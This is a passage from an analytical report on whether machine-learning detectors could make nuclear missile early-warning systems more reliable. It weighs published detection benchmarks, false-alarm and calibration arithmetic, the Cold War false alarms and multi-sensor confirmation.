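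Shanahan also wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems. But NC3 includes the systems that warn leaders, so if SciTec's description of FORGE is accurate, AI was already part of NC3 when the Space Force accepted FORGE that month. Shanahan may have been thinking of systems closer to the president's decision. Hays wrote four months later that the United States had made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the "critical decision nodes" of NC3, a narrower claim that fits the evidence better.

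Hays supports a limited role for AI and groups its possible uses by risk. He rates monitoring the condition of sensors and flagging anomalies for operators as low risk. He rates sorting information in command centres as medium risk because it changes what leaders see. His high-risk group includes automatic threat assessment that relies on models nobody can inspect or verify and leaves people less time to decide. The Space Force's virtual operator could be low or medium risk, depending on whether it highlights events or removes them.

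Hays's general advice is to value resilience over speed, because a faster system may skip confirmation by a second sensor. His views are his own, not the Federation's. Like Shanahan, he argues from the general weaknesses of AI, since no AI failure in missile warning is publicly known.

### Automated warning and automated launch

Automated warning alerts people to an apparent attack, while automated launch sends the order to fire. Public debate often confuses the two. Promises that a human will always decide whether to launch don't settle how much of the warning a machine may produce.

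The best-known example of automation in nuclear launch is Perimeter, a Soviet reserve system that entered service in 1985. Once the leadership had authorised its use with a preliminary command, its sensors would look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and the system would check whether the General Staff could still communicate. If there had been explosions and the links were dead, authority would pass to a small crew in a deep bunker. The crew could then launch special rockets that would fly over the country and radio firing orders to the remaining missiles. According to the journalist David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand*, Soviet officials considered a version without the crew but did not build it.

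Perimeter did not act on launch warning, so a satellite false alarm caused by sunlight could not have set it off. The system may have made false alarms less dangerous, since leaders who trusted it to retaliate after their deaths had less reason to fire before the first warhead landed.

A government could still have a reason to remove the human crew. The NSCAI commissioners noted that leaders might trust a machine more than their own officers to carry out a launch order. Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz tested another reason, credibility, in *Out of the Loop* (2025), using survey experiments on British members of parliament and the public. They found that in an imagined crisis over a Russian invasion of Estonia, nuclear threats backed by an automatic launch system could be more credible than threats that left the decision to people.

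In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said that Perimeter was still on duty. Much less is public about any Russian use of machine learning in missile warning. Hays forecasts that both Russia and China will put increasingly sophisticated AI into their nuclear command systems, but does not report a known programme. Russia has few working satellites and so less data to sort than the United States, which weakens the case for using AI to help overloaded operators. The case for using it to save time is stronger, because Russian officers may have to rely on radar alone and so have less warning.

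## How would machine learning detect a launch, and where could it go wrong?

A launch detector turns a stream of infrared images into a short report of what took off, from where and in which direction. The software works in stages, and at each stage engineers can write the rules or train a model on examples. Armed forces publish almost nothing about how trained detectors perform on real warning data. Most of the public evidence comes from research on infrared small-target detection, which means finding objects only a few pixels wide in heat images.

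*Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (Bouwmans, Zakharova and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 1,000 papers on detecting small targets in infrared images and lists early-warning systems among the uses. About 64 per cent of the methods it covers use deep learning, which trains a many-layered program called a neural network by adjusting the numbers inside it. At least 70 per cent of the papers come from Chinese laboratories.

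### From heat images to a report

The sensor on a warning satellite records a grid of pixels, each holding the strength of the infrared light from one patch of the scene. The exhaust of a distant missile fills only a few pixels, so it has no shape to recognise. Conventional software usually begins by correcting each frame for known differences between the sensor's pixels, but a trained model can sometimes work without that correction. Researchers at OroraTech, a German company that detects wildfires from orbit, studied small models that search uncorrected mid-infrared images for fires (*On-Orbit Real-Time Wildfire Detection Under On-Board Constraints*, 2026).

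The software then removes the background. The Top-Hat filter, an old hand-written method, makes a copy of the image without any bright spot smaller than a chosen size, then subtracts the copy from the original, leaving only the small bright spots. Other hand-written methods split the scene into a repetitive background and a few exceptions. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) write in *FeedbackSTS-Det* that simple filters do well against uniform backgrounds but struggle with clutter, because a small bright piece of cloud also survives the subtraction. A neural network learns from images in which people have marked the targets, and can pick up differences between a cloud edge and a target that nobody has managed to write down as a rule.

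A conventional program marks as a candidate each pixel that stands out from its surroundings by a set margin. Large missiles are easy to detect this way. *A Computational Framework for Cross-Domain Mission Design and Onboard Cognitive Decision Support* (2026) calculates that the exhaust of an intercontinental missile, seen from geosynchronous orbit, would be about 780,000 times as strong as the sensor's own noise. Detection would be practically certain even at a setting that allows one false alarm per million decisions. The calculation leaves out sunlit clouds, which can also be very bright. A trained model could hardly improve the detection of large missiles, but it might help with fainter targets and with bright things that are not missiles.

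A neural network scores each pixel between 0 and 1 for how much it resembles part of a target. Researchers commonly keep every pixel that scores above 0.5, according to *Rethinking Evaluation of Infrared Small Target Detection* (Pang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), though that threshold is only a convention.

A single bright point proves little, so the software next looks for a track. Hand-written rules link points in successive frames and keep only the chains whose speed and acceleration a rocket could produce. A multi-frame network instead takes in a short sequence of images at once and learns what movement to expect. In Huang and colleagues' design, information also passes backwards through the sequence, so later frames can correct errors in earlier ones. The software also has to count the missiles correctly, because officers have used the size of an apparent attack to judge whether it was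 real. Launches close together can blur into a single spot, and Bouwmans and colleagues treat separating them as a distinct problem that needs its own methods.

Changes in brightness over time are further evidence of a launch. A missile's exhaust tends to brighten as the missile climbs out of the dense air, and its brightness dips when one stage burns out and the next ignites. Conventional software compares these patterns with recorded ones, whereas a trained model learns the typical patterns from examples. Huang and colleagues describe methods that treat each pixel's brightness as a signal over time and search it for anything abnormal.

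The software can then estimate the type of missile from its speed and height. Engineers can calculate much of this from physics, but Dichter, in *Machine Learning for Launch Assessment*, a 2021 study for the US Air Force Research Laboratory, considers calculating where a rocket is going this way too slow for live use. He instead compares the new flight with a library of past launches. His method stretches or squeezes each pair of flight records in time until they match as closely as possible, measures the remaining difference, and picks the most common missile type among the three closest launches. The work cited in *Advanced Prediction of Hypersonic Missile Trajectories with CNN-LSTM-GRU Architectures* (2025) tells glide vehicles from ballistic warheads using pieces of their trajectories. It became more accurate as time passed after liftoff, so this kind of software is least reliable early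 in the flight, when a warning system needs the answer.

The last stage produces a measure of confidence. A rule-based system can show which tests a signal passed, or grade the alarm by the number of missiles, as the Soviet system did. A trained model gives a score that looks like a probability but may not match how often the model is right.

### What published tests have found

Huang and colleagues compared their network with 22 other methods, some hand-written and some trained, and retrained every network themselves. One of their two test collections, IRSatVideo-LEO, has 200 sequences and 91,022 images. It combines real satellite images with simulated satellite motion and contains no recordings of missile attacks. The table shows some results on this collection. The false-alarm rate is the number of pixels per million that a method wrongly marked as part of a target.

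| Method | Kind | Frames used | Targets found | False pixels per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-Hat | Hand-written | One | 27.5% | 3.3 |
| 4DISDT | Hand-written | Several | 78.2% | 1.8 |
| DNA-Net | Trained | One | 0.9% | 0.2 |
| ACM | Trained | One | 72.9% | 7.3 |
| ResUNet_RFR | Trained | Several | 90.8% | 6.0 |
| FeedbackSTS-Det-T2 (Huang and colleagues) | Trained | Several | 95.3% | 0.55 |

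The best trained network found more targets than the best hand-written method and marked less than a third as many false pixels. But four of the trained single-frame networks found fewer targets than Top-Hat, a hand-written method. One of them, RPCANet, marked about half of all pixels as targets. Both hand-written and trained methods did better when they used several frames.

The study's results call for caution, partly because Huang and colleagues designed the winning network and also trained its competitors. One competitor, DNA-Net, found under 1 per cent of the targets in this study but 91 per cent or more in some of Pang and colleagues' tests on other images. Its failure may therefore come more from the training run or the particular images than from the design. The winning network's results also varied. On Huang and colleagues' other collection, which adds artificial disturbances and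 noise to real infrared images, it found 97.4 per cent of targets but marked 14.4 false pixels per million, about 26 times as many as on the satellite images.

Trained detectors can also find faint targets. *From Points to Targets* (2026) tested a method that learns from a single marked point per target, so people don't have to outline each one. With 20 false pixels per million allowed, it found more than 96.6 per cent of the targets with the weakest signals in one collection, and 98.6 per cent of those covering ten pixels or fewer. The results were less impressive when counted by whole image. In two other collections, the method missed at least one target in 6.5 and 8.6 per cent of images.

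Dichter's study is one of the few to use real flights. He collected second-by-second height and speed data for 122 launches from the public webcasts of three rocket makers. He repeatedly removed one launch from this library and tested whether the software could identify a piece of it up to 30 seconds long. With the best settings, it misidentified the rocket family 12.2 per cent of the time and the destination (suborbital, low orbit or beyond) 12.0 per cent of the time. After 20 seconds of data, it identified every suborbital sample correctly. That result is the most relevant to warning, because a ballistic missile also flies a suborbital path. However, the library held only nine suborbital launches, and Dichter drew samples from them repeatedly, so the perfect score is much weaker evidence than it seems. He also started from clean data on height and speed, whereas a warning system must first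 extract them from images.

### A year of continuous watching

Because a warning satellite watches continuously, even a rate of 0.55 false pixels per million would produce many errors. Suppose a sensor produced one image per second at the size used in Huang and colleagues' tests, 256 by 256 pixels. With 65,536 pixels in each image, the detector would wrongly mark one about every 28 seconds, or about 1.1 million a year. To cut that to one a year, engineers would have to reduce the rate about a million-fold, to one in two trillion. A sensor with more pixels or a faster frame rate would need an even lower rate.

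A false pixel is not yet a false alarm, because the software also requires a track. If the errors were random, like static, they would seldom line up. Suppose the software ignored a marked pixel unless the same pixel or one of its eight neighbours also lit up in each of the following frames. The expected number of false tracks a year would be:

N × p × (9p)^(k − 1)

N is the number of pixels examined in a year (about 2.07 trillion), p is the false-alarm rate per pixel, and k is the number of consecutive frames. With two frames, about six false tracks a year would pass by chance, compared with one in about 36,000 years with three.

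Real errors can persist. Sunlight on a high cloud, for example, can stay in nearly the same place for many frames, so it passes the test that removes random noise. Huang and colleagues' network already examines several frames together, so the errors it still makes are probably the persistent kind. The estimate of one false track in 36,000 years would therefore be far too optimistic for a real system, and is mainly useful for showing that random noise is the easier problem.

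A warning centre also cannot work out from the usual false-alarm rate how many alarms to expect. Pang and colleagues define this rate as the area of all false targets divided by the area of all images. Ten false targets of one pixel each therefore count the same as one of ten pixels, although the ten could cause ten separate alerts. Pang and colleagues criticise the measure for undercounting small false targets, which are the size that matters here. A warning centre would need the number of false tracks per year at its chosen threshold, measured on its own sensors.

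### Too few attacks to learn from

A model learns from examples, and no one has a recording of a nuclear missile attack. Real targets are also very rare compared with everything else in the images. OroraTech's researchers face the same imbalance with young wildfires, which may appear as a single warm pixel in a large scene, and they have few labelled examples. A model trained on such data can be right almost every time by always reporting that nothing is there.

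An engine burns in much the same way whether a rocket carries a warhead or a weather satellite, so peaceful launches and missile tests supply many useful recordings. Even weather satellites pick up some of them. CIRA's *rocket launch*, a catalogue from an atmospheric research institute in Colorado, includes the heat of the Artemis II Moon rocket in April 2026. *Satellite signatures of the Roman Space Telescope launch*, from CIMSS, a similar institute in Wisconsin, shows a Falcon Heavy in near-infrared and infrared images one minute after liftoff on 30 August 2026. Military satellites record far more. Hayes's figure of six to 20 missiles on an uneventful shift implies thousands a year.

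These recordings are more useful for some rockets than for others. Weather satellites detect large rockets more easily, and CIMSS's *How Small of a Rocket Signature can GOES “see”?* reports that a first look at images of a July 2024 launch showed no visible exhaust from a small Firefly rocket, which has about a tenth of the thrust of a Falcon 9. Popular rockets also make up most of any launch library. Of Dichter's 122 launches, 100 came from one manufacturer, and he names sparse data as the more fundamental cause of his errors. A launch on an unusual path had no close match, so the software had to choose among less similar ones.

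Peaceful launches are therefore good training data for detecting a single rocket, and Dichter's results suggest that they help distinguish suborbital flights from orbital ones. They are poorly suited to attack assessment because a test missile and an attacking one can look the same for the first few minutes, and no library of tests contains the many simultaneous launches that a large attack would involve.

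### Reliance on simulated launches

Engineers often use simulation to fill gaps in flight data. Dichter estimates that a classifier needs thousands of flight records to cover what a single rocket can do, and he planned to extend his own library with simulated flights. He also cites a study that classified five types of ballistic missile from simulated flight data. Eckert (2020), in *On the Classification of Intermediate Range Missiles During Launch*, added simulated radar noise to simulated flights.

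A model trained on simulated data may learn patterns that hold in the simulation but not in the real world. Simulated missiles and simulated noise both follow the equations and assumptions of the people who wrote the program. If those people never thought of a particular cause of confusion, the training data will contain no example of it, and testing the model on more data from the same program will not reveal the gap.

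Engineers can reduce the problem by simulating as little as possible. The satellite dataset that Huang and colleagues used is only partly simulated. Its backgrounds come from real satellite images, so a detector that performs well on it has at least dealt with real clouds and coastlines. This supports using simulation as a supplement when training a detector to reject backgrounds. For identifying missiles, the convincing test would be to train a model on simulated flights and score it on recordings of real ones, which governments hold and seldom release. Dichter's study shows that a small version of this test is possible with public data.

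### Conditions that differ from the training data

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets in use. Pang and colleagues measured its effect on 14 neural networks. They trained each network on IRSTD1k, a collection of infrared images, then tested it on other images from that collection and on images from a second collection, NUDT. All 14 did worse on NUDT. The median share of targets found fell from 91 to 78 per cent, and the median number of pixels wrongly marked as targets rose from about 19 to about 104 per million.

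The change of data caused the drop, since the NUDT images were not especially hard. When Pang and colleagues trained the same 14 designs on NUDT images, every design found at least 96 per cent of the NUDT targets, under a slightly more generous rule for counting a hit. A change of data can also make the task easier. All 14 networks trained on IRSTD1k found a larger share of the targets in a third collection, SIRST, than in IRSTD1k itself. An engineer who knew only the results on familiar images could not have predicted either outcome.

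A missile-warning model could encounter data unlike its training data for many reasons. A country might build a new missile, or a new satellite might join older ones whose sensors respond differently. A war would fill the images with more fires, explosions and launches than the training data ever contained, so the model would be least reliable when leaders were most inclined to believe an alarm.

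Engineers can add an out-of-distribution alarm, a separate check on whether an input resembles the training data. If it does not, the software prompts the operator to disregard the score and look at the raw data. A simple version could build on Dichter's method, which already measures how far a new flight is from the nearest recorded one. A large distance could trigger the alarm. Dichter used the distance only to choose a match, so his study does not show that this would work.

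Evidence from the wider field is also thin. Bouwmans and colleagues complain that researchers score their detectors after the fact and have no good way to measure beforehand how difficult an image is, apart from the target's brightness against the clutter. Researchers have begun to propose such measures. Missile warning poses a further difficulty because a real attack would also be unlike anything in the training data, so an out-of-distribution alarm would sound for both a strange cloud and a nuclear attack. The alarm could properly warn officers not to rely on the model, but they could not use it to distinguish between the two.

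### Scores that do not match real frequencies

A detector is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right, so about 90 per cent of the events it scores at 0.9 should be real launches. Ordinary training does not guarantee calibration, and neural networks are often overconfident. Pang and colleagues follow the usual practice of describing pixel scores as probabilities, but they measure performance by counting hits and false alarms at a fixed threshold. A detector can do well on those measures even if its scores are badly calibrated.

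Even a score that was calibrated in training can mislead in use, because it depends on how common launches were in the training set. Suppose half of the training examples were launches and the model gives an event a score of 0.99. With launches that common, the odds in favour of a launch are 99 to 1. If only 1 in 10,000 candidate events in real use is a launch, the same evidence gives odds of about 1 to 100. The chance of a launch is then about 1 per cent, not the 99 per cent that an officer might take the score to mean.

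The standard way to fix miscalibrated scores is to compare them with outcomes on data the model has not seen, then adjust them to match. Warning centres have enough data to do this for the question "is this a rocket launch?", with thousands of launches and far more harmless events, and they could recalibrate as conditions changed. But they have no real cases for the question "is this an attack?", so no adjustment can ensure that a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of attack.

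A less misleading output would report only the strength of the evidence, for example that such a signal is 500 times as common among launches as among other events. Officers would combine this with their own judgement of how likely a launch was before the signal. This would be harder to interpret quickly than a percentage, which is a serious drawback when people have minutes to respond.

### Deliberate deception

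An opponent could try to fool the detector by hiding a launch or making something harmless look like one. In *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology, Mishra and Reiner (2025) list reliably resisting such manipulation among the technical problems that may take more time to solve for military use. They also warn that AI systems become more attractive targets for cyberattack as armed forces depend on them more.

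Rule-based detectors can also be deceived, but trained models have an additional weakness because they may rely on features of the data that no person would consider important. An opponent who obtained the model, or a close copy, could search for those features privately. An opponent who tampered with the training data could affect the model before anyone used it.

Deceiving an infrared warning system would be much harder than altering an image file, because the deceiver would have to change what a satellite detects from hundreds or thousands of kilometres away. A nuclear-armed state also has little reason to fake an attack on its enemy, since the enemy might fire back. It would more plausibly try to hide a launch. A third party that wanted two other states to fight would have a motive to fake one, but would face the same physical obstacles.

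Keeping the model secret, carefully controlling its training data and adding a second sensor that works on different physics all make deception harder. The second sensor helps only if the same trick does not affect both. None of these measures guarantees that a model will resist deception, and Mishra and Reiner's judgement that the problem remains open is fair.

### Outputs that operators cannot trace

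Engineers can trace a rule-based detector's mistake to a rule, but Huang and colleagues' network has about 5.7 million adjustable numbers that can all contribute to a score, and nobody can read the reason for an alarm from them. This makes it harder for an officer to decide whether to believe an alarm, and for engineers to prevent another false one.

Mishra and Reiner write that planners of nuclear systems have historically preferred reasoning that is transparent, predictable and verifiable. They link this preference to deterministic systems, in which the same input always gives the same output. A neural network can be deterministic too if engineers stop changing it after training. That would help with testing, but it would not make the network's reasoning any easier to follow.

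Some researchers build hand-written mathematics into the network so that people can interpret each layer. RPCANet, the network that marked half of all pixels in Huang and colleagues' test, is designed this way. It did much better in Pang and colleagues' tests, where it found 89 per cent of the targets in the collection it had trained on, though most of the other networks found more. Interpretable design may help engineers work out why a model failed, but it does not protect the model from failing.

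Dichter's approach is easier to trace because each answer comes with the past launches that produced it. An officer could see which three launches led the software to classify a flight as suborbital, and could check how closely the flight resembled them. Dichter's software is also far simpler than a neural network, and it works on tracks that other software has already extracted. A traceable method may well be good enough for identifying a missile's type from its track.

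### Using the model only to reject noise

The most cautious use of machine learning is to place the model after a conventional detector and allow it only to discard candidate detections, so that it could never raise an alarm the old software would not have raised. This design also suits the available data, because a satellite records clouds, reflections and sensor faults every day but may never record an attack. Engineers could run every recorded launch through the model and count how many it discarded.

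The closest published evidence comes from the detection of gas leaks. *Fully Automatic Trace Gas Plume Detection* (2026) describes a system that searches satellite data for plumes of methane and other gases. A trained model identifies possible plumes, and a physical model of how the gas absorbs light then scores them. The combination far outperformed machine learning alone. In two years of data from EMIT, a NASA instrument on the International Space Station, it found 157 methane releases that earlier searches had missed.

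In that system, a physical check determines whether to accept what the trained model detects, whereas in a noise filter the trained model determines which events to discard. The result is therefore better evidence for putting a physical check on a trained detector than for letting a trained model discard events. Missile warning could combine the two. For example, engineers could prevent the filter from discarding any track that accelerates like a rocket, or any group of events that appear at the same time.

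A filter of this kind might discard a real attack. The guarantee that it adds no false alarms also holds only while the conventional detector's threshold is unchanged. If commanders lowered that threshold because they trusted the filter to remove the extra clutter, some of that clutter would get through and cause false alarms that the old system would not have raised.

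## Would machine learning have prevented the past false alarms?

Of the five best-known false alarms, machine learning could plausibly have prevented only the Soviet one of 1983. A trained detector would probably have made the same mistake in 1960 and 1995, and it could not have affected the faults that caused the 1979 and 1980 alarms. Each alarm also had a remedy that needed no machine learning.

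| Alarm | Where the error entered | Would a trained model there have removed it? | Remedy without machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1960 | Radar processing, which mistook the moon for missiles | Probably not | Compare each track with the moon's position |
| November 1979 | Computers, where test data reached live screens | No, and it might have confirmed the attack | A separate test computer |
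| June 1980 | Computers, where a chip altered outgoing messages | Perhaps, but less reliably than an exact check | Compare each message with its source |
| September 1983 | Satellite detection, which mistook sunlit clouds for launches | Possibly, with the right recordings | A second satellite at another angle |
| January 1995 | Launch notice, which probably never reached the radar crew | Probably not | Send notices straight to the warning centre |

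### Errors that arose after the sensors

In 1979 and 1980 the satellites and radars correctly detected no attack, so a better detector would not have kept the false missiles off the screens.

Engineers could instead put a trained model later in the chain to judge whether an attack on the screen looked genuine. This might have made the 1979 false alarm worse, because engineers would have had to train the model on simulated attacks, and the screens that day were showing one. The model might have learned to treat the oddities that made officers doubt the display as signs of an attack. NORAD removed the cause by running its tests on a separate computer.

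In June 1980, a model trained on ordinary message traffic might have flagged the missile counts that suddenly appeared in place of the usual zeros. But a genuine attack warning would have looked just as unusual. Comparing each message with its source data distinguishes a false warning of this kind from a real one exactly, and requires no training examples. NORAD's attempt to recognise the error with software failed within three days.

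Machine learning might also have helped by predicting that the equipment was about to fail. The smaller alarm of 28 May was an early sign, but NORAD had kept no records of such errors, so a program would have had no data to train on. If NORAD had kept records, an engineer could have checked them for signs of failure without machine learning.

### The moon over Greenland

Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) write in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that rule-based software often performs poorly in novel situations, because it can only follow the rules its programmers gave it. The moon alarm was such a case. A trained model learns from examples instead, but the radar was new in October 1960, and its designers were unlikely to have collected recordings of an object they had not thought of. The model might have given the moon any score. At best, a separate check for unfamiliar inputs would have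 warned the crew not to trust the result.

Engineers could have found the problem through shadow operation, running the new system on live data without acting on its output. About a month would probably have been enough, because the moon passes through nearly its full range of positions in that time. A programmer could then have added a check against the moon's position, which astronomers can calculate years ahead.

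### Sunlight on high clouds

The 1983 alarm is the strongest case for machine learning, because the error began in detection and software can learn to recognize reflections. But that reflection depended on high clouds in the right place near an equinox, and the Soviet system had been in service through only one earlier equinox. Unless earlier test satellites had recorded a similar reflection, the available training data might not have included one, whereas ten years of recordings would probably have included several.

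A network trained on image sequences might also have rejected the clouds because they barely moved, even if its training data had not included that geometry. A hand-written rule about movement might have worked too.

According to The New Atlantis, an American journal on technology and society, the computers had already gone through "28 or 29 security levels" before the decision fell to Petrov, so a lack of checks was apparently not the problem. If that count is right, those checks presumably all relied on the same satellite's data, and a trained filter would have added one more check on that data.

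Once engineers understood the cause, they could calculate when the sun, a satellite and a missile field would line up, and treat reports from those periods as doubtful. A trained filter might learn much the same rule from examples. Either approach could make the system less likely to report a real launch from Montana during those predictable periods. The Soviet Union apparently kept a backup satellite over the Atlantic, which avoided this problem because a cloud reflecting sunlight at one satellite would be unlikely to reflect it at the other.

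Horowitz and colleagues suggest changing the screen, which showed Petrov the words "launch" and "missile strike" when the satellite had measured only a flash. Displaying "flash" instead would have made it easier for him to question the alarm, though he would have needed an extra step to interpret it. A trained classifier normally does the opposite, since its purpose is to decide whether a flash is a launch.

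### The rocket and the letter

The Russian radar in 1995 measured a real rocket correctly. A model that compared the rocket's track with past flights, as Dichter's does, would have looked for the closest match, which was probably a Trident. Recordings of earlier scientific launches from Andøya would not have helped, because those rockets were smaller. The model would probably have repeated the mistake, perhaps with a high score that made it more convincing.

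Software that reads text could have been more useful. A language model today could probably extract the dates, landing areas and rocket type from Norway's diplomatic note and put them on the radar crew's screens. But the model would need to receive the note, and in 1995 the note apparently wasn't passed on to the crew. A standard form sent directly to the warning centre would solve that, and it could also ask for the rocket's maximum height, which Norway's note left out.

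### Would automation have kept the safeguards that worked?

In 1979 and 1980 officers compared the displays with data straight from the sensors, and in 1983 Petrov's crew examined the satellite's picture. A more automated system could keep this safeguard cheaply by maintaining a data line that bypasses the software. But militaries automate largely because operators have too much data to examine. Alarms are far rarer than the events the sensors detect, so engineers could still show officers the raw data behind every alarm. That would help officers reject a false alarm, but not notice an attack that the software had wrongly discarded.

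Russian satellites were the second sensor in 1995, and they detected no launches from the American missile fields. An automated system could still use the satellites, but if it gave officers only a single verdict, it could hide the disagreement between the satellites and the radar.

In June 1980, command posts received conflicting information, which was another clue that the alarm was false. A system that sent every post the same processed picture would have removed that clue, but the loss would be small because only random faults cause such mismatches.

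The hardest safeguard to automate is Petrov's judgment that five missiles were too few for a real attack. The Soviet program instead raised its warning from a launch to a missile attack as the count rose. An engineer could program Petrov's reasoning as a rule that small attacks are unlikely. But in 1995, Russian planners feared that an attack might begin with a single missile meant to blind their radars, and the rule would have dismissed that missile. Petrov could use the argument more safely because it was only one of his reasons for doubting the warning.

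Horowitz and colleagues report that Petrov put the odds of a real strike at 50/50, yet he told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. A program that made the same estimate and was set to report any attack at even odds would have confirmed the alarm.

### How scholars read the same cases

Nathan Orlando, a political scientist at Benedictine College, argues broadly for human judgement in "Salvific User Error" (*Survival* 68.2, April-May 2026), published in the journal of the International Institute for Strategic Studies. According to RTVI, a Russian-language news outlet, Orlando argues from the alarms of 1960 and 1983 that people have prevented disaster by disregarding instructions when common sense required it. He thinks AI handles new situations badly and that even a small change from routine can mislead it. He would let it analyse data and make systems more reliable, but not decide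 whether to launch.

The 1960 alarm supports his point about novelty. His account of 1983 is weaker because he claims that Petrov's superiors would almost certainly have ordered a launch, which conflicts with Podvig's evidence on Soviet procedure. His larger theme also fits only one of the five cases well. Americans resolved the alarms of 1979 and 1980 largely by following procedure, checking the sensors and holding conferences. Those alarms support the case for well-designed checks as much as the case for officers willing to break the rules.

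Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz made a similar argument in War on the Rocks in August 2026. They write that several Cold War alarms could have led to mistaken retaliation if a person had not detected the error, and that modern software also fails, citing the flight-control program that contributed to two fatal crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX. That program used no machine learning and acted on faulty readings from a single sensor, so the crashes support adding a second sensor more than they count against trained models.

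Critics of AI, including Orlando in *Survival*, often draw on evidence about language models. Orlando cites simulated conflicts in which such models escalated, and ChatGPT-4's inability to explain its reasoning. A speaker in Texas National Security Review's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026) suggests that fast algorithms could give leaders more time in early warning, but says that more people argue the opposite, pointing to errors like ChatGPT's wrong answers. These errors are relevant to software that summarises events for a commander, but they are weak evidence about a network that looks for rocket exhaust in infrared images.

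In *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, Messmer (2025) says AI in early warning could give leaders more time to de-escalate, but she fears a false alarm from a neural network whose reasoning nobody can follow. The 1983 alarm only partly supports that fear, because the software that gave Petrov no explanation for its warning was conventional, not a neural network.

The essay *AI In The Line Of Fire* suggests that the alarms of 1979, 1983 and 1995 might have ended worse if AI had governed the response. For 1979, this depends less on the type of software than on which data it received. A program connected only to the displays would have received data showing an attack by more than 200 missiles, while one connected directly to the sensors would have received data showing no launches.

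Nazir and Imtiaz, in *The Algorithm and the Bomb* (2026), argue that military AI in all nine nuclear-armed states is faster, more confident and more opaque than Petrov's console, and that its builders intend it to shorten the time between detection and decision. American commanders have asked for faster options, but the public evidence about warning systems is far too limited to support the claim for all nine states.

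### The limits of five cases

All five alarms ended without war, so there is no failure to compare them with. The people involved judged every alarm correctly, but an officer or a machine that dismissed every alarm without looking at the evidence would have the same record. The cases therefore offer no evidence on whether people or software would recognise a real attack.

Five successes are also weak evidence of reliability. If people had a 45 per cent chance of failing to stop each alarm, they would still stop five in a row about one time in 20 (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the record therefore rules out only failure rates above about 45 per cent. Even this calculation treats the alarms as repeated trials of one system, although they involved two countries and 35 years of changing equipment.

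The response to the 1983 alarm depended heavily on one officer, and a different officer might have confirmed the alarm. Johnson (2026) argues in *Foxes And Hedgehogs In Human-Machine Nuclear Decision-Making* that flexible decision-makers who think in probabilities will treat a machine's advice differently from those who hold firmly to a doctrine.

Famous alarms are also an unusual sample, because people remember them partly for their strange causes. Few people remember the hundreds of lesser events that led American officers to hold conferences around 1980. If many of these had ordinary, recurring causes, a model would have had plenty of examples to learn from. Machine learning might help most by resolving such events sooner, a benefit that a study of five famous alarms would miss.

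## Do sensors combined by an algorithm still confirm one another?

Two sensors that make unrelated mistakes are far more reliable together than either is alone. Dual phenomenology, the American practice of checking a satellite's report against radar, depends on this. Software that merges the data from both sensors can find fainter missiles and track them sooner. It can also weaken the check, because a single program then interprets both sensors' data.

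### Why a second sensor is worth so much

The illustrative satellite detector gave one false alarm every two years, and only about 0.2 per cent of its alarms were real. Suppose a radar now checks each alarm. It confirms 99 per cent of real attacks and wrongly confirms 1 in 1,000 false alarms. The chance that an alarm confirmed by both sensors is real is:

P(real | both) = (R × c) ÷ (R × c + F × q)

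R is the expected number of real alarms a year (0.00099), and c is the share of them that the radar confirms (0.99). F is the number of false alarms a year (0.5), and q is the chance that the radar wrongly confirms one (0.001). The radar would confirm 0.00098 real alarms and 0.0005 false ones a year, so a confirmed alarm would be real about two times in three. A false alarm would be confirmed only once in 2,000 years on average.

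The radar needs an error rate of only 1 in 1,000 to achieve this, because the two sensors' error rates multiply. But if a warning needs both sensors, the system misses about 2 per cent of attacks instead of 1 per cent, and more where the radar has gaps in its coverage.

### Faults that both sensors share

The error rates multiply only if the radar's mistakes have nothing to do with the satellite's. A common-cause failure is one fault that makes several supposedly independent checks fail together. Reliability engineers often write the share of failures with a common cause as β. If the radar always confirms a false alarm that comes from a shared fault, the formula becomes:

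P(real | both) = (R × c) ÷ (R × c + F × [β + (1 − β) × q])

With β at 5 per cent, the system would produce a doubly confirmed false alarm about every 39 years, and the chance that a confirmed alarm is real would fall from 66 to about 4 per cent. Even a radar that made no mistakes of its own would leave that chance at about 4 per cent. For a confirmed alarm to be as likely real as false, shared faults would have to cause no more than about 1 in 1,000 false alarms.

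The same fault is harder to notice in a crisis. If the chance of attack is 1 in 10 a year, an alarm confirmed by two independent sensors is real 99.5 per cent of the time. If 5 per cent of faults are shared, it is real 79 per cent of the time. Leaders who assumed independence would then feel certain of an attack when there was a one in five chance that no missiles were coming.

The 5 per cent is an assumption, and operators would struggle to measure the true figure. They would see about 20 false alarms in 40 years. If the assumption is right, one of these on average would have a shared cause, and the chance that none would is more than one in three.

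Shared faults seldom arise in the sensors, which rely on different physics. They are more likely in the equipment that handles both sets of data. In the American system that Hayes describes, one communications processor receives the sensors' event reports and sends out the combined result. The 2011 instruction also provides for a "catastrophic failure" that disables both the main satellite processing site and its survivable counterpart, after which crews would follow preset rules and report by voice. Hayes also describes two burst water pipes at Strategic Command's old headquarters in the winter of 2010–11, which caused serious outages and displaced staff for several days. The outages did not cause a false alarm, but one leak disrupted otherwise unrelated systems because they were in the same building.

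A harmless rocket can also defeat the check even when nothing malfunctions. It gives off real heat and returns a real radar echo, so both sensors correctly detect a rocket.

### What fusion gains

The main attraction of sensor fusion is that it can combine weak signals into strong evidence. Suppose a satellite detects a glow that is 30 times as common among launches as among other events, and a radar detects an echo with the same ratio. If each sensor reports only signals at least 500 times as common among launches, neither will report anything. Software that receives both signals can multiply the two figures, get 900 and raise an alert.

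This matters most for targets that are hard to detect. Cruise missiles and bombers give off far less heat than a ballistic missile's exhaust, so a satellite may never get a clear signal from them.

Fusion also lets tracking start sooner. A satellite's track shows roughly where a missile will rise above the radar's horizon, so the radar can concentrate its search there and add its first echoes to the existing track. The software can continue if one sensor fails, and noise in any single sensor has less effect on the result.

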